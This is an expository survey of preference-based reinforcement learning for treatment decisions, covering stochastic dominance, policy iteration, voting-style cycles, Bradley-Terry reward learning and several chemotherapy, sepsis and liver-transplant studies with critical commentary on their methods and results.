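A policy can lead to many trajectories, each with its own probability. With numeric rewards, the program averages their rewards, weighted by probability. When rewards are not numeric, Fürnkranz and colleagues compare policies by stochastic dominance. For each outcome, they take the probability of reaching that outcome or one at least as good. One policy ranks above another if this probability is at least as high for every outcome and higher for at least one.

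In the partial order of the three outcomes for the woman with pneumonia, recovery (A) ranks above both survival on dialysis (B) and death (C), but B and C are incomparable.

| | A | B | C | At least as good as A | At least as good as B | At least as good as C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 70% |
| Policy 2 | 40% | 35% | 25% | 40% | 75% | 65% |
| Policy 3 | 45% | 10% | 45% | 45% | 55% | 90% |

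Policy 1 ranks above policy 2 because it has the higher probability in all of the last three columns. It does not rank above policy 3, even though more than twice as many patients die under policy 3, because policy 3 has the higher probability in the last column, which counts A and C but not B. A judge who won't say whether dialysis is better than death therefore can't use this ranking to choose between policies 1 and 3.

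A policy is then optimal if no other policy ranks above it, and there may be many optimal policies. A dose is a top choice for a patient state if at least one optimal policy prescribes it there. To find the next-best doses, one removes the optimal policies and repeats the process with the rest. Patient states are ranked by the trajectories that start in them. A state is in the top rank if at least one undominated trajectory can start there, however unlikely that trajectory is.

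The theory lacks a replacement for backward induction. Q-learning adds the current reward to the value of the next state, but rankings provide no numbers to add. Fürnkranz and colleagues did not have an equivalent equation for preferences. They also left open under what conditions choosing the best dose in each state would produce the best overall policy.

### Preference-based policy iteration

They therefore let the program find out by simulation which dose is better. The method runs in rounds:

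1. Start with a policy that picks doses at random, and take a sample of patient states.
2. Choose one of these states and two doses, say 0.4 and 0.7. Simulate ten pairs of patients who start in that state. In each pair, one patient gets 0.4 this month and the other gets 0.7, and both follow the current policy afterward.
3. Apply the ranking rule to each pair and count the wins for each dose.
4. If one dose wins significantly more often, record that it is better in this state. Otherwise record nothing. Do the same for every pair of doses and every state in the sample.
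5. Train a model on these records that can rank all the doses for any patient state. The new policy always gives the top-ranked dose.
6. Go back to step 2 with the new policy. Stop when the policy barely changes or after ten rounds.

Step 4 uses a sign test, which calculates how often such a lopsided count would occur if both doses were equally likely to win. Fürnkranz and colleagues set the threshold at 10%. In a one-sided test, 8 wins out of 10 are enough. If the test leaves out incomparable pairs and only three pairs remain, winning all three is not enough.

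The model in step 5 is a label ranker, which sorts a fixed set of options based on a description of the case. Here it ranks four doses based on the patient's tumor size and toxicity. Each of the six pairs of doses has its own logistic regression classifier, which splits one vote between the two doses. For example, the classifier comparing doses 0.7 and 0.4 might give 0.8 of its vote to 0.7 and 0.2 to 0.4. The dose with the most votes across all its pairs ranks first.

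Pairwise comparisons also let a program learn from more of the simulated states. The older method that Fürnkranz and colleagues adapted learns from a state only if one action is significantly better than all the others. They compared the methods on two standard control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a car out of a valley. With nine possible actions, the older method could use 27% of the sampled states in the pole problem and 15% in the car problem, while the preference-based method could use 78% and 54%. Both problems have ordinary numeric rewards, so comparisons can help a program learn even where scores exist.

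The method needs a simulator that can put two patients in exactly the same state and treat them differently, which Fürnkranz and colleagues call a strong prerequisite. Most medical reinforcement learning uses hospital records alone, but this method cannot, because records contain only one trajectory per patient.

### The first chemotherapy experiment

Like Zhao and colleagues, Fürnkranz and colleagues trained their policy on 1,000 simulated patients over six months and tested it on 200 new ones. Each month, the policy could choose a dose of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 or 1.0. They left out a dose of 0 because doctors usually continue some chemotherapy to prevent a relapse. They compared the policy with each of the four doses held constant and with random dosing.

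None of the six policies outperformed another on both average worst toxicity and average final tumor size. A stricter comparison includes strategies that randomly assign each patient to one of several constant doses. Some of these strategies outperform random dosing on both measures, but none outperforms the learned policy on both.

Cheng and colleagues reported only these two measures. The later paper also compares the policies on each patient's probability of surviving all six months. The learned policy had a lower death rate than the other five, and the difference was statistically significant. The paper gives the policies' average ranks but not their death rates, so a reader can't tell how many lives the learned policy would save.

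The baselines were also weak. Random and constant dosing ignore the patient's condition, so a policy that responds to it should do better. No baseline was trained with the numeric reward that Fürnkranz and colleagues had criticized. Their experiment therefore shows that a program can learn a sensible policy from a partial order, but not that a partial order works better than a numeric reward.

### Policies that beat each other in a circle

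Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2014) made that comparison in a paper also called *Preference-based reinforcement learning*. They rank whole policies instead of single doses and use a simpler criterion than stochastic dominance. One policy ranks above another if its trajectories are preferred to the other's more often than the reverse. Cheng and colleagues had already used this criterion to define preferences between doses.

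This criterion sometimes produces no best policy. Suppose all patients survive with the same worst toxicity, so only the final tumor size matters. Each of three policies leads to one of three tumor sizes with equal probability.

| Policy | Possible final tumor sizes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| K | 0.1, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.5 |
| L | 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.5 |
| M | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.5 |

If one patient follows K and another follows L, there are nine equally likely combinations. K's patient has the smaller tumor in five of them, because 0.1 is smaller than all three of L's results, and 0.6 and 0.8 are each smaller than 0.9. L also beats M in five of nine combinations, and M beats K in five of nine. A doctor who always switched to the policy that beats the current one would cycle through all three. Comparing average tumor sizes would show a tie, but averaging requires treating tumor sizes as amounts and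 not just as ranks.

The same circles occur in elections, and Busa-Fekete and colleagues borrow their remedies from voting theory. A Condorcet winner is a candidate that no other candidate beats, and there is none here. The Smith set is the smallest group whose members all beat everyone outside it. If a fourth policy, N, loses to K, L and M, those three form the Smith set. The Copeland ranking orders policies by how many others they beat, so K, L and M have two wins each and N has none. Busa-Fekete and colleagues use this ranking because it always places members of the Smith set above all other policies. In this example, it rules out N but doesn't separate the other three. The ranking also depends on which policies are included, so adding one can change the order of the others.

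Busa-Fekete and colleagues also prove that a Condorcet winner exists if the doctor may choose among policies by lottery, provided that the policies and the patient's responses vary smoothly and preferences depend only on the patient's states. In the example, a doctor who drew K, L or M with equal probability at the start of treatment would win at least as often as she lost against each of them. Few patients would welcome having their treatment chosen at random. To prove that a winner exists without a lottery, the researchers need a further condition, which they call quite strong.

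Counting wins can also undo the rule's priority on survival. Suppose 10% of patients die under one policy and 40% under another, but survivors of the deadlier policy always have slightly lower toxicity and a slightly smaller tumor than survivors of the safer one. The deadlier policy wins whenever its own patient survives, which happens in 60% of pairs. The safer policy wins only when its patient survives and the other dies, in 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of pairs. In the remaining 4%, both die. The deadlier policy therefore ranks higher despite having four times as many deaths. Stochastic dominance would leave the two unranked, because the safer policy offers a higher chance of survival. Counting wins thus introduces a tradeoff between deaths and milder side effects that nobody chose.

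### Evolutionary search by races

Busa-Fekete and colleagues search for a good policy among smooth formulas that turn tumor size and toxicity into a dose. A few weights determine each formula's shape. In each generation, the program draws seven sets of weights, keeps the best three, and shifts the distribution toward those three before drawing the next seven. This process uses only the order of the candidates, so the search needs no numeric reward if the program can order them another way.

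It does so with a race. The program simulates a few patients under each policy and compares every trajectory of one policy with every trajectory of another. The win share s is the fraction of these comparisons that the first policy wins, with incomparable pairs counted as half a win. After n patients per policy, the true win share lies, with probability at least 1 − δ, within

s ± √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

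With 100 patients per policy and 95% confidence, this interval is s ± 0.14, so a win share above 64% is enough to decide a single comparison. The race needs wider intervals because it makes many comparisons at once. It continues until the top three policies are clear or the program reaches its limit, which Busa-Fekete and colleagues set at no more than 100 patients per policy. The number of patients needed grows with 1/(s − ½)², so halving the distance between s and ½ quadruples it.

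### Rankings against the numeric reward

Busa-Fekete and colleagues again used the chemotherapy simulator, with six months of treatment and up to 10,000 training trajectories for each method. The new evolutionary search and the earlier policy iteration learned from rankings, while the original evolutionary search and SARSA, a relative of Q-learning, learned from a numeric reward. They evaluated each policy on 300 simulated patients and repeated the training 100 times. They tuned the evolutionary search for the numeric reward and reused those settings for the ranking version, so the tuning did not favor rankings.

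Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe their set-up as the same as in earlier work, but two parameters are swapped. In Zhao's simulator, and in the version that Fürnkranz and colleagues used, the tumor equation multiplies toxicity by 0.15 and the toxicity equation multiplies tumor size by 0.10. Busa-Fekete and colleagues give these factors as 0.10 and 0.15, probably because Zhao's paper lists the toxicity equation first. With the swapped values, toxicity falls more slowly after a cure, so their results are not directly comparable with those of Fürnkranz and colleagues.

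In the first simulation, SARSA learned fastest and earned about as much total reward as the other methods. The older ranking method, policy iteration, earned less reward than the other learning methods. But until about 4,000 training trajectories, survival was better with both ranking methods than with the numeric methods. Survival was poor throughout, and the scale on the plots ends at 20%.

Such a high death rate leaves little to learn from. As Busa-Fekete and colleagues point out, if a fraction p of patients die under each of two policies, both patients die in p² of pairs, and the rule can't rank those pairs. At a death rate of 80%, at least 64% of pairs are incomparable. In another 32%, one patient survives and the other dies. Toxicity and tumor size can affect the comparison only in the remaining 4%, where both patients survive, so the ranking methods in this simulation were in effect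 learning from survival alone.

For the second simulation, Busa-Fekete and colleagues changed the death rate to exp(−8 + 1.5Y + 1.5X), so more patients survived. The plots show survival between 15% and 45%. The two ranking methods did no better than constant or random dosing on the numeric reward, but they outperformed every other method on survival and learned faster. Busa-Fekete and colleagues concluded that the numeric reward does not capture the real objective in this simulation.

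This is the best evidence for rankings in either paper, but it is evidence against only one particular reward. The rule puts survival first, while the reward mixes survival with frequent rewards for changes in toxicity and tumor size, so it is unsurprising that the methods trained on the rule did better on survival. Neither paper tested the obvious alternative, a reward of 1 for survival and 0 for death. Without discounting, the best policy under that reward is by definition the one with the best survival. Such a reward would ignore how survivors fare, but the claim about survival doesn't depend on that.

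The numeric methods may also have had a worse reward than the original. The original gives +5 only when toxicity or tumor size falls by at least 0.5, but the formula that Busa-Fekete and colleagues print gives +5 for any change below +0.5. A patient whose toxicity and tumor size both increase by 0.4 in a month would then receive 10 points. If this is more than a misprint, the numeric methods were learning from a formula that rewards slow deterioration, and the poor survival of their patients is weak evidence about numeric rewards in general.

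### Who did the ranking

In all of these experiments, a program rather than a clinician ranked the trajectories. It applied a rule written by the researchers to the simulator's exact values for toxicity and tumor size. The researchers chose to put survival first. Many doctors would agree with that choice for a curable cancer, but some patients with an incurable cancer would not.

A human judge could hardly make as many comparisons as the program does. Policy iteration needs 60 comparisons for every patient state in the sample, ten for each of the six pairs of doses. A race between two policies with 100 patients each involves 10,000. Busa-Fekete and colleagues acknowledge that asking an expert may be costly, and suggest training a model to answer some of the questions instead.

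Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) designed *APRIL* to learn from a human expert. The program shows the expert one new trajectory at a time, and the expert says only whether it is better than the best one so far. The program uses these answers to learn a utility, which is a weighted sum of the time a trajectory spends in different kinds of states. To limit the number of questions, it picks the next policy to show by estimating which one is most likely to lead to a better choice.

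They also used the chemotherapy simulator, with Zhao's original factors, a 12-month treatment and a patient who starts with a tumor size of 1.3 and no toxicity. After about 15 rankings, their method caught up with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from expert behavior. Inverse reinforcement learning had found the best policy by its second round, but it started from a complete expert trajectory. A doctor could realistically answer 15 yes-or-no questions, but here too a formula stood in for the expert. It chose the trajectory with the lower sum of tumor size and toxicity at the end, weighting the two equally.

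Akrour and colleagues ask for less precision than a numeric reward requires, but their program still uses a number to guide its choices. Most later work does the same. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) assumes that every trajectory has a hidden utility and that people choose more reliably when two utilities are further apart. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (2022) keeps strict priorities among goals but still expresses the goals as rewards. *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) proposes a sum of efficacy and toxicity, weighted by each patient's estimated preferences.

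According to *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), comparing whole trajectories is now the most common form of preference in the field, because experts can easily judge a complete course and its result. But it is hard to tell which states and actions made the difference. Fürnkranz and colleagues did this by rerunning the same patient on another dose, which is possible only in a simulator. Estimating a hidden score for each step is one way to do this from records.

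## Learning a reward from pairwise comparisons

A program can learn a hidden numeric reward for each step from pairwise comparisons, so nobody has to set it by hand. A judge says which of two trajectories is better, and the program looks for the rewards that best explain the judge's answers. Researchers who work this way agree that hand-set numbers are often arbitrary, but they still want a numeric reward so that they can use Q-learning and backward induction as usual.

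### From answers to numbers

Most of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Give each trajectory a positive strength, and suppose the judge picks each of two trajectories with a probability proportional to its strength. With strengths of 3 and 1, the judge picks the stronger one 75% of the time. Returns can be negative but strengths can't, so the model uses exp(R) as the strength of a trajectory with return R. The probability that the judge prefers trajectory 1 is then

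P(1 over 2) = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))]

If the returns are 2 and 1, the strengths are 7.39 and 2.72, and the probability is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. Equal returns give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

To learn a reward, the program works backward from the judge's answers. It starts with a guess at the reward for each state and treatment, usually computed by a neural network, and adds up the rewards in each trajectory to get its return. From the returns, it calculates the probability P of each answer the judge gave. It then adjusts the reward to maximize the product of these probabilities, called the likelihood. In practice, it minimizes a loss, the sum of −log P over all the answers. With returns of 2 and 1, an answer in favor of trajectory 1 adds 0.31 to the loss, and the opposite answer adds 1.31. The less probable answer also moves the returns about 2.7 times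 as much (0.73 / 0.27).

The model assumes that odds multiply. If a judge prefers A to B with odds of 3 to 1, and B to C with odds of 2 to 1, the model implies that the judge prefers A to C with odds of 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. No set of returns can reproduce a cycle like the one among policies K, L and M, where K beats L, L beats M and M beats K, each in five of nine pairings. The model fits this cycle best by giving all three policies the same return.

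### What comparisons leave open

Many rewards fit the same answers equally well. Adding 10 to every trajectory's return changes neither the probabilities nor the best policy. Adding a constant to every step is harmless only if all trajectories have the same length. If one patient leaves intensive care after 6 steps and another stays for 18, an extra 0.1 per step changes the gap between their returns by 1.2, enough to turn an even choice into a 77% preference for the longer stay.

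Comparisons also don't determine the scale of the reward. Some judges are more consistent than others, so many versions of the model multiply the returns by a consistency parameter α. Returns of 20 and 10 with α = 0.1 give the same probabilities as returns of 2 and 1 with α = 1. Researchers usually set α to 1, which doesn't change which policy is best. But a 73% preference could then come from a consistent judge who finds the two trajectories close or an inconsistent one who finds them far apart.

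For any one pair, the size of the reward gap depends entirely on how consistently the judge chooses. If a judge picks trajectory 1 in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting gap is 1. If the judge picks it all 100 times, a larger gap always fits better, and only a penalty on large rewards or stopping training early keeps the gap from growing. Comparisons from a perfectly consistent judge therefore show the order of the outcomes but not the distances between them, which matter when outcomes are uncertain. For the woman with pneumonia, the choice between certain survival on dialysis and an even chance of recovery or death depended on whether dialysis scored 60 or 40.

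Comparisons constrain only the sum of the rewards in a trajectory. A return of 2 over three steps could be (2, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 2), and comparisons can distinguish these only if similar steps recur in other trajectories in different combinations. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because reward shaping can move reward between steps without changing the best policy. But if only very sick patients in the records received high doses of vasopressors, the comparisons can't determine whether the drug or the illness should lower the reward, and the two resulting rewards lead to different policies.

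### Treatment goals as the judge

Xu, Kamra and Liu, in *Treatment Recommendation with Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, learned rewards for simulated patients with cancer and sepsis. No doctor compared anything. The researchers stated a treatment goal in advance, such as survival, and a program applied it to each pair of trajectories. The method repeats four steps:

1. Two policies with different starting parameters each treat the same simulated patient.
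2. The treatment goal determines which trajectory is better, or that neither is.
3. The program updates the reward with the Bradley-Terry loss.
4. Both policies update to earn more of the new reward.

For cancer they used Zhao's chemotherapy simulator with four possible doses and six months of treatment. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

| Method | Survival | Final tumor size plus toxicity |
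|---|---|---|
| Best constant dose (0.4) | 19.9% | 2.22 |
| Zhao's hand-written reward | 18.8% | 2.28 |
| Policy iteration from rankings | 21.8% | 2.21 |
| Reward of +1 for survival, −1 for death | 27.0% | 1.16 |
| Best weighted sum from a grid search | 29.0% | 0.66 |
| Learned reward, goal of survival | 31.5% | 0.46 |
| Learned reward, goal of survival and low tumor size plus toxicity | 31.3% | 0.39 |

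The experiment compares the learned reward with a reward for survival alone, a comparison that earlier chemotherapy studies lacked. Survival was 4.5 percentage points higher with the learned reward and varied less between training runs (a standard deviation of 1.4 points, compared with 3.0). Training two policies with the survival reward and keeping the better one raised survival only to 27.4%, so a second attempt doesn't explain the gap.

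The learned reward probably helped because it gave feedback every month instead of once at the end. It didn't provide a better goal. When the goal is survival, the comparisons contain only the information in the +1 and −1 rewards, and both approaches aim at the same best policy. When Xu, Kamra and Liu varied the hand-set rewards for survival and death between 1 and 100 in size, the best values differed between random seeds. Their result supports using learned rewards as a training aid, but it doesn't show that comparisons capture what doctors want.

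Zhao's reward did worse than a constant dose in this experiment, although it had beaten every constant dose in the original study. The experiment used a different algorithm from the original's Q-learning, so the low figure may be due to the algorithm as much as the reward.

With survival as the goal, only about 2,000 of 10,000 pairs had a winner. When the program ignored the rest, it learned false preferences between them, giving one of two equally bad trajectories a 75% chance of winning, and the resulting policies had unsatisfactory survival. When Xu, Kamra and Liu counted each unranked pair as half a win for each side, survival rose above 30%. This method treats incomparable outcomes as equally good, which is reasonable for two deaths when the goal is survival. But if a patient declined to rank dialysis against death, it would record her as indifferent between them, though she never said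 she was.

The sepsis simulator models inflammation over 100 hours. Between hours 5 and 18, the policy decides whether to filter the patient's blood for two hours, based on only 8 of the 19 variables that drive the disease. Two versions of the learned reward gave slightly higher survival than hand-written rewards, with 6.79% and 14.50% fewer filtering operations. Using a weighted sum of survival and operations as the reward led to the fewest operations but lowered survival. The learned reward also transferred to a task in which each operation lasted four hours. At the start of training, a reward trained on the two-hour operations gave better survival than one learned from scratch.

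### One goal before another

In the cancer experiments, some weighted sums achieved small tumors or low toxicity but very low survival. A rule that puts survival first avoids this, but Xu, Kamra and Liu still reduced the rule to a single reward. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* describes LORI, a method that learns several rewards and their order of priority. It compares two options on the most important reward and considers the next one only if the difference is too small to matter.

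For each goal i, LORI learns a reward rᵢ and a tolerance εᵢ. With the consistency parameter set to 1, the probability that option x is clearly better than option y on that goal is

P(x better on i) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(y) − εᵢ))]

The same formula with x and y exchanged gives the probability that y is clearly better, and whatever remains is the probability of no real difference. With two goals, the overall probability is

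P(x over y) = P(x better on 1) + P(no real difference on 1) × P(x better on 2)

The LORI paper tests this on simulated chemotherapy, where the goal is first to keep a patient's average white blood cell count at 5 or more, and then to make the tumor as small as possible. The simulated doctors chose at random half of the time. From 1,000 comparisons of their patients' trajectories, LORI learned rewards that predicted 92.4% of new comparisons. A single reward learned from the same comparisons predicted 89.1%, and inverse reinforcement learning from the doctors' behavior reached 88.1%. The simulated expert preferred the trajectories from LORI's policy to the doctors' 71.5% of the time. It preferred those from the single reward's policy 65.7% of the time, and those from the best possible policy 75.1% of the time.

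LORI had an advantage in this test because the simulated expert used the same two-goal formula that LORI fits. When the expert used a single reward instead, LORI still did best, but by a smaller margin.

Its other example uses real decisions about liver transplants. In the United States, hospitals offer donated livers first to the sickest patients on the waiting list, and doctors may decline an offer in the hope of a better match. The researchers used 2019 records of 4,070 patients and 3,942 livers to extract about 2.45 million comparisons between the patient who received a liver and another who could have. They described each patient by need (how soon the patient would die without a transplant) and benefit (how many days of life it would add). A single learned reward weighted one day of need the same as about 1.6 days of benefit, however large the difference. LORI instead put need first,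 with a tolerance of about 65 days.

Three invented patients show how much this changes. Patient E has 40 days more need than D and would gain 100 days less from the liver. Patient F differs from E by the same amounts. With the published coefficients, the rewards give these probabilities:

| Choice | Single reward | LORI |
|---|---|---|
| D over E | 58% | 58% |
| E over F | 58% | 58% |
| D over F | 65% | 45% |

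Under LORI, D beats E and E beats F on benefit, because each pair differs in need by 40 days, which is within the tolerance. D and F differ by 80 days, which exceeds the tolerance, so F beats D on need. A tolerance can therefore produce a cycle of preferences, which the Bradley-Terry model can't produce.

When the other patient would benefit far more, the paper's coefficients imply that a gap of 65 days gives the needier patient only about a 50% chance of getting the liver, and that a 95% chance requires a gap of nearly 280 days. This doesn't support the paper's claim that a gap of more than 65 days guarantees the needier patient the liver. The order of priorities is more convincing because it matches the written rule that need determines who gets the first offer, but this also means that the example mostly recovers a known rule.

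### Which comparisons to ask for

LORI's liver example had millions of comparisons because every organ allocation produced some. But a doctor comparing treatment histories can answer only a limited number of questions, so the choice of questions matters. Xu, Kamra and Liu found that their program learned most when two equally strong policies competed, and least when the opponent chose doses at random.

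Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method for choosing the questions when the program has only past records. Their method, Sim-OPRL, builds its own simulator from those records, so it can create pairs of trajectories that no hospital ever recorded. In its practical version it works as follows:

1. Train five models of how patients respond to treatment, each on a different random sample of the records.
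2. Train five reward models on the comparisons collected so far, again on different samples.
3. For each reward model, find the best policy in the simulator, with a penalty for treatments whose effects the five patient models disagree about.
4. Simulate patients under these policies, and pick the pair of trajectories on which the reward models disagree most about the winner.
5. Ask the expert about that pair, and go back to step 2.

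If the five reward models give trajectory 1 anywhere from a 20% to a 90% chance of being preferred, the expert's answer will count strongly against some of them. If their estimates all fall between 85% and 90%, the answer will probably add little information. An older method also selects pairs on which the models disagree, but it takes them from the records, which may include many poor treatments that no sensible policy would use. With Sim-OPRL, the expert instead compares trajectories from policies that might be the best. The final policy maximizes the average learned reward minus penalties for disagreement among the reward models and among the patient models.

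Better patient records reduce the number of comparisons needed. In the theory, this number is proportional to 1 / (ε − ε_T)², where ε is the acceptable shortfall from the best possible policy and ε_T is the part of that shortfall caused by imperfect knowledge of how patients respond. If the acceptable shortfall is 20 points on a scale of 100, and ε_T rises from 5 to 15, the program needs nine times as many comparisons. If the acceptable shortfall is below ε_T, more comparisons can't be relied on to help.

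The medical test used a sepsis simulator with 1,440 patient states and three treatments (antibiotics, a vasopressor and ventilation), each either on or off. The program learned from 10,000 simulated patients whose doctors nearly always chose the best treatment. The revised *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports that Sim-OPRL needed 225 comparisons to come within 20 points of the best policy, while the older method needed 642. A method that could try treatments on new simulated patients needed 75. Pace and colleagues originally reported 830 comparisons for Sim-OPRL, 2,246 for the older method and 18,856 for random pairs. Sim-OPRL needed about a third as many comparisons as the older method in both versions, so that ratio is more dependable than the counts themselves.

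A doctor could feasibly make 225 comparisons, which would take seven and a half hours at two minutes each, but no doctor took part. The simulator's true reward, +1 for survival and −1 for death, generated the answers according to the rule the method was trying to recover. Pace and colleagues suggest that hospitals, which carefully control access to patient data, may find it easier to show experts invented patients than real ones. The experts would then judge the simulator's predictions, and they might not notice if a treatment looked good only because the simulator was wrong about it.

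### Scores from discharge summaries

Hospitals already hold many written judgments of how treatment went, because doctors write a discharge summary of the illness, treatment and result when a patient leaves or dies. Tan and colleagues used these summaries to learn the fourth of the sepsis rewards they compared, with a method they call CN-PR. It is the most complete attempt so far to learn a medical reward from preferences in real records.

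Their 25,370 intensive care stays come from a Boston hospital, and 3,877 of the patients died. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read each summary and gave the patient's course a score from 1 to 5:

| Score | Course |
|---|---|
| 1 | Death after a sudden collapse that treatment might have prevented |
| 2 | Death after a long or largely irreversible decline |
| 3 | Survival with severe lasting damage or near the end of life |
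| 4 | Survival with partial recovery |
| 5 | Survival with good recovery |

Under the model's instructions, dialysis that began during the stay and continues at discharge strongly favors a 3, but dialysis that began before the illness does not. Discharge to hospice also favors a 3. For the woman with pneumonia, recovery (A) would probably earn a 4 or 5, survival on dialysis (B) a 3, and death after four days on life support (C) a 2. The scale therefore ranks B above C, a pair the partial order left incomparable. It also ranks a slow death above a sudden one, for reasons that concern the quality of care more than the patient's experience.

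The model also gave each summary a relevance score from 0 to 1 for how much information it contained about sepsis treatment. One patient needed norepinephrine only briefly, received two stents for heart disease and went home. The model gave his course a 4 and the summary a relevance score of 0.82.

Three clinicians, all coauthors of the paper, independently scored 150 of the summaries. The model gave the same score as a clinician 72% of the time, and two clinicians agreed 74% of the time. Nearly all the disagreements were by one point. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalizes large disagreements more, was 0.910 between the model and the clinicians and 0.917 among the clinicians. Agreement was lower for relevance, at 0.66 and 0.68.

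The model appears to apply this scale about as well as a doctor. But the clinicians used the same scale and instructions, so the check doesn't show that they or patients would have chosen this scale. Weighted kappa also makes the model look better than it is, because much of the score comes from the easy distinction between patients who died and patients who went home.

### From scores to a reward

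Tan and colleagues then paired patients with different scores and treated the higher score as the preferred trajectory. Their loss for a pair is a modified Bradley-Terry loss:

L = w · log[1 + exp(m − (R₁ − R₂))]

w = Δ · η₁ · η₂  m = m₀ + αΔ

Here Δ is the difference in scores, and η₁ and η₂ are the two relevance ratings. The preferred return should exceed the other by a margin m, and α sets how fast this margin grows with Δ. A further term penalizes large rewards. With w = 1 and m = 0, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

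For example, suppose that m₀ = 0 and α = 0.5, and that all the patients in two pairs have relevance ratings of 0.9. The scores are 5 and 2 in the first pair, which compares a survivor with a patient who died, and 5 and 4 in the second. If the returns are 2 and 1 in both pairs, the first pair adds 2.37 to the loss, about six times as much as the 0.38 added by the second.

The margin also sets the distances that consistent answers leave undetermined. It treats the scores as evenly spaced, so the step from death to survival with severe damage (2 to 3) counts as much as the step from partial to good recovery (4 to 5). The method therefore still relies on numbers set by hand. The language model was instructed to score each patient separately, and the program computed the comparisons from those scores, so CN-PR is closer to learning from ratings than its name suggests.

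The reward is a neural network that takes the patient's 48 measurements and the two drug doses at each step. The summaries are not an input, so a hospital could use the resulting policy without them. Before training the policy, Tan and colleagues clip extreme rewards and pass the rest through tanh, which limits them to between −1 and 1. This preserves the order of rewards for single steps, as they note, but it can change which of two trajectories has the higher total. For example, rewards of 3 and 0 add up to more than two rewards of 1.4, but after applying tanh the totals are 1.0 and 1.8. The policy may therefore be trained on a somewhat different ranking of trajectories from the one learned from the comparisons.

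### What the correlations show

The learned reward had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the language model's scores on patients held back from training. The next table shows the correlation between each reward, summed over a patient's stay, and the patient's outcome. Organ-support-free days are days in the first week when the patient was alive and needed no vasopressor, ventilator or dialysis. The discharge score runs from 0 for death or hospice to 7 for going home without further care.

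| Reward | Death | Organ-support-free days | Time to end of shock | Fluid dose | Vasopressor dose | Discharge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN-PR | −0.57 | 0.48 | −0.22 | −0.18 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| CN-PR without relevance ratings | −0.55 | 0.44 | −0.19 | −0.16 | −0.26 | 0.55 |
| Survival only | −0.64 | 0.38 | −0.08 | −0.02 | −0.15 | 0.41 |
| SOFA and lactate | −0.63 | 0.30 | −0.03 | −0.06 | −0.08 | 0.40 |
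| NEWS2 | −0.48 | 0.22 | −0.12 | −0.07 | −0.17 | 0.41 |
| CN-PR with shuffled scores | 0.03 | −0.06 | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.12 | −0.02 |

CN-PR's correlation of −0.57 with death is close to the strongest possible. When 15% of patients die, a reward that gives every patient a different value can't go beyond about −0.62, even if it ranks every death below every survival. Ties between patients allow a slightly stronger correlation, which is how the survival reward can reach −0.64. CN-PR therefore comes close to separating deaths from survivals completely. But the scale already placed every death below every survival, so this mostly shows that the network learned its training signal.

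The correlation with the discharge score is also partly built in, because the language model read where each patient went after discharge, with instructions on how to interpret each destination. Organ-support-free days overlap with the scale because both reflect death and dialysis. Drug doses and the time to the end of shock overlap with it less. CN-PR correlates with them more strongly than any other reward does, but still weakly.

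As a control, Tan and colleagues randomly reassigned the scores among patients and retrained the reward. The correlations almost vanished, so the network and training procedure don't produce them from just any scores. The control can't show whether the original correlations reflect good treatment or mild illness, because shuffling breaks the scores' link to both.

That separation is difficult because each comparison involves two different patients. Xu, Kamra and Liu compared two treatments of the same simulated patient, so any difference in outcome came from the treatment and chance. In CN-PR, a patient with mild sepsis may score 5 and one with septic shock and advanced cancer may score 2, whatever their doctors did. The second patient probably also received more vasopressors, so the network may learn to penalize the drug when the illness caused the low score. The network penalized higher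 doses in patients with little organ failure, but in the sickest patients it favored moderate doses over minimal treatment, as many doctors would.

Hindsight adds to the problem because doctors write the summary after they know how the patient fared, and the language model's input includes that outcome. The scores therefore reflect luck as well as the quality of care, just as a reward based on survival does. This luck averages out over thousands of patients unless the sicker patients also receive different treatment, as they do in intensive care.

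### Agreement with the policy

Tan and colleagues compare policies by relating patients' outcomes to the distance between their doctors' doses and each policy's recommendations. The regressions adjust for age, other illnesses, organ failure, lactate, ventilation and the shock index (heart rate divided by blood pressure) at the start. The table shows the change in each outcome when the distance increases by one standard deviation.

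| Outcome | CN-PR | SOFA and lactate | Survival only | NEWS2 | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death (log-odds) | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| Organ-support-free days | −0.84 | −0.64 | −0.62 | −0.49 | 0.21 |
| Hours to end of shock | 7.79 | 5.35 | 5.12 | 6.46 | −4.17 |
| Discharge score | −0.47 | −0.38 | −0.33 | −0.30 | 0.06 |
| Fluid per step (mL) | 60.7 | 16.8 | 17.8 | 32.0 | 14.5 |
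| Vasopressor per step | 4.86 | 3.80 | 3.57 | 1.83 | 0.90 |

A log-odds coefficient of 0.48 means the odds of death are 62% higher for each standard deviation increase in distance. CN-PR has the largest coefficient in every row except death, which Tan and colleagues take as evidence of faster recovery and lighter treatment.

However, a useless policy that recommends no vasopressor and very little fluid to everyone would also look excellent on every row of the table. The distance between a doctor's choice and this policy is the size of the dose. Sicker patients receive larger doses, so patients whose treatment was far from the policy would die more often, recover more slowly and use more drugs. On some rows this would be true by definition, because Tan and colleagues count a patient as in shock for as long as a vasopressor is running, and a day with a vasopressor is not a support-free day.

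CN-PR's policy recommends more treatment for sicker patients and favors minimal treatment for milder cases. The regressions suggest that distance from this policy reflects severity, since it accounts for much of what the shock index would otherwise explain. In the regression for organ-support-free days, the shock index has a coefficient of −0.74 when the model includes distance from the random policy and −0.26 when it includes distance from CN-PR's policy.

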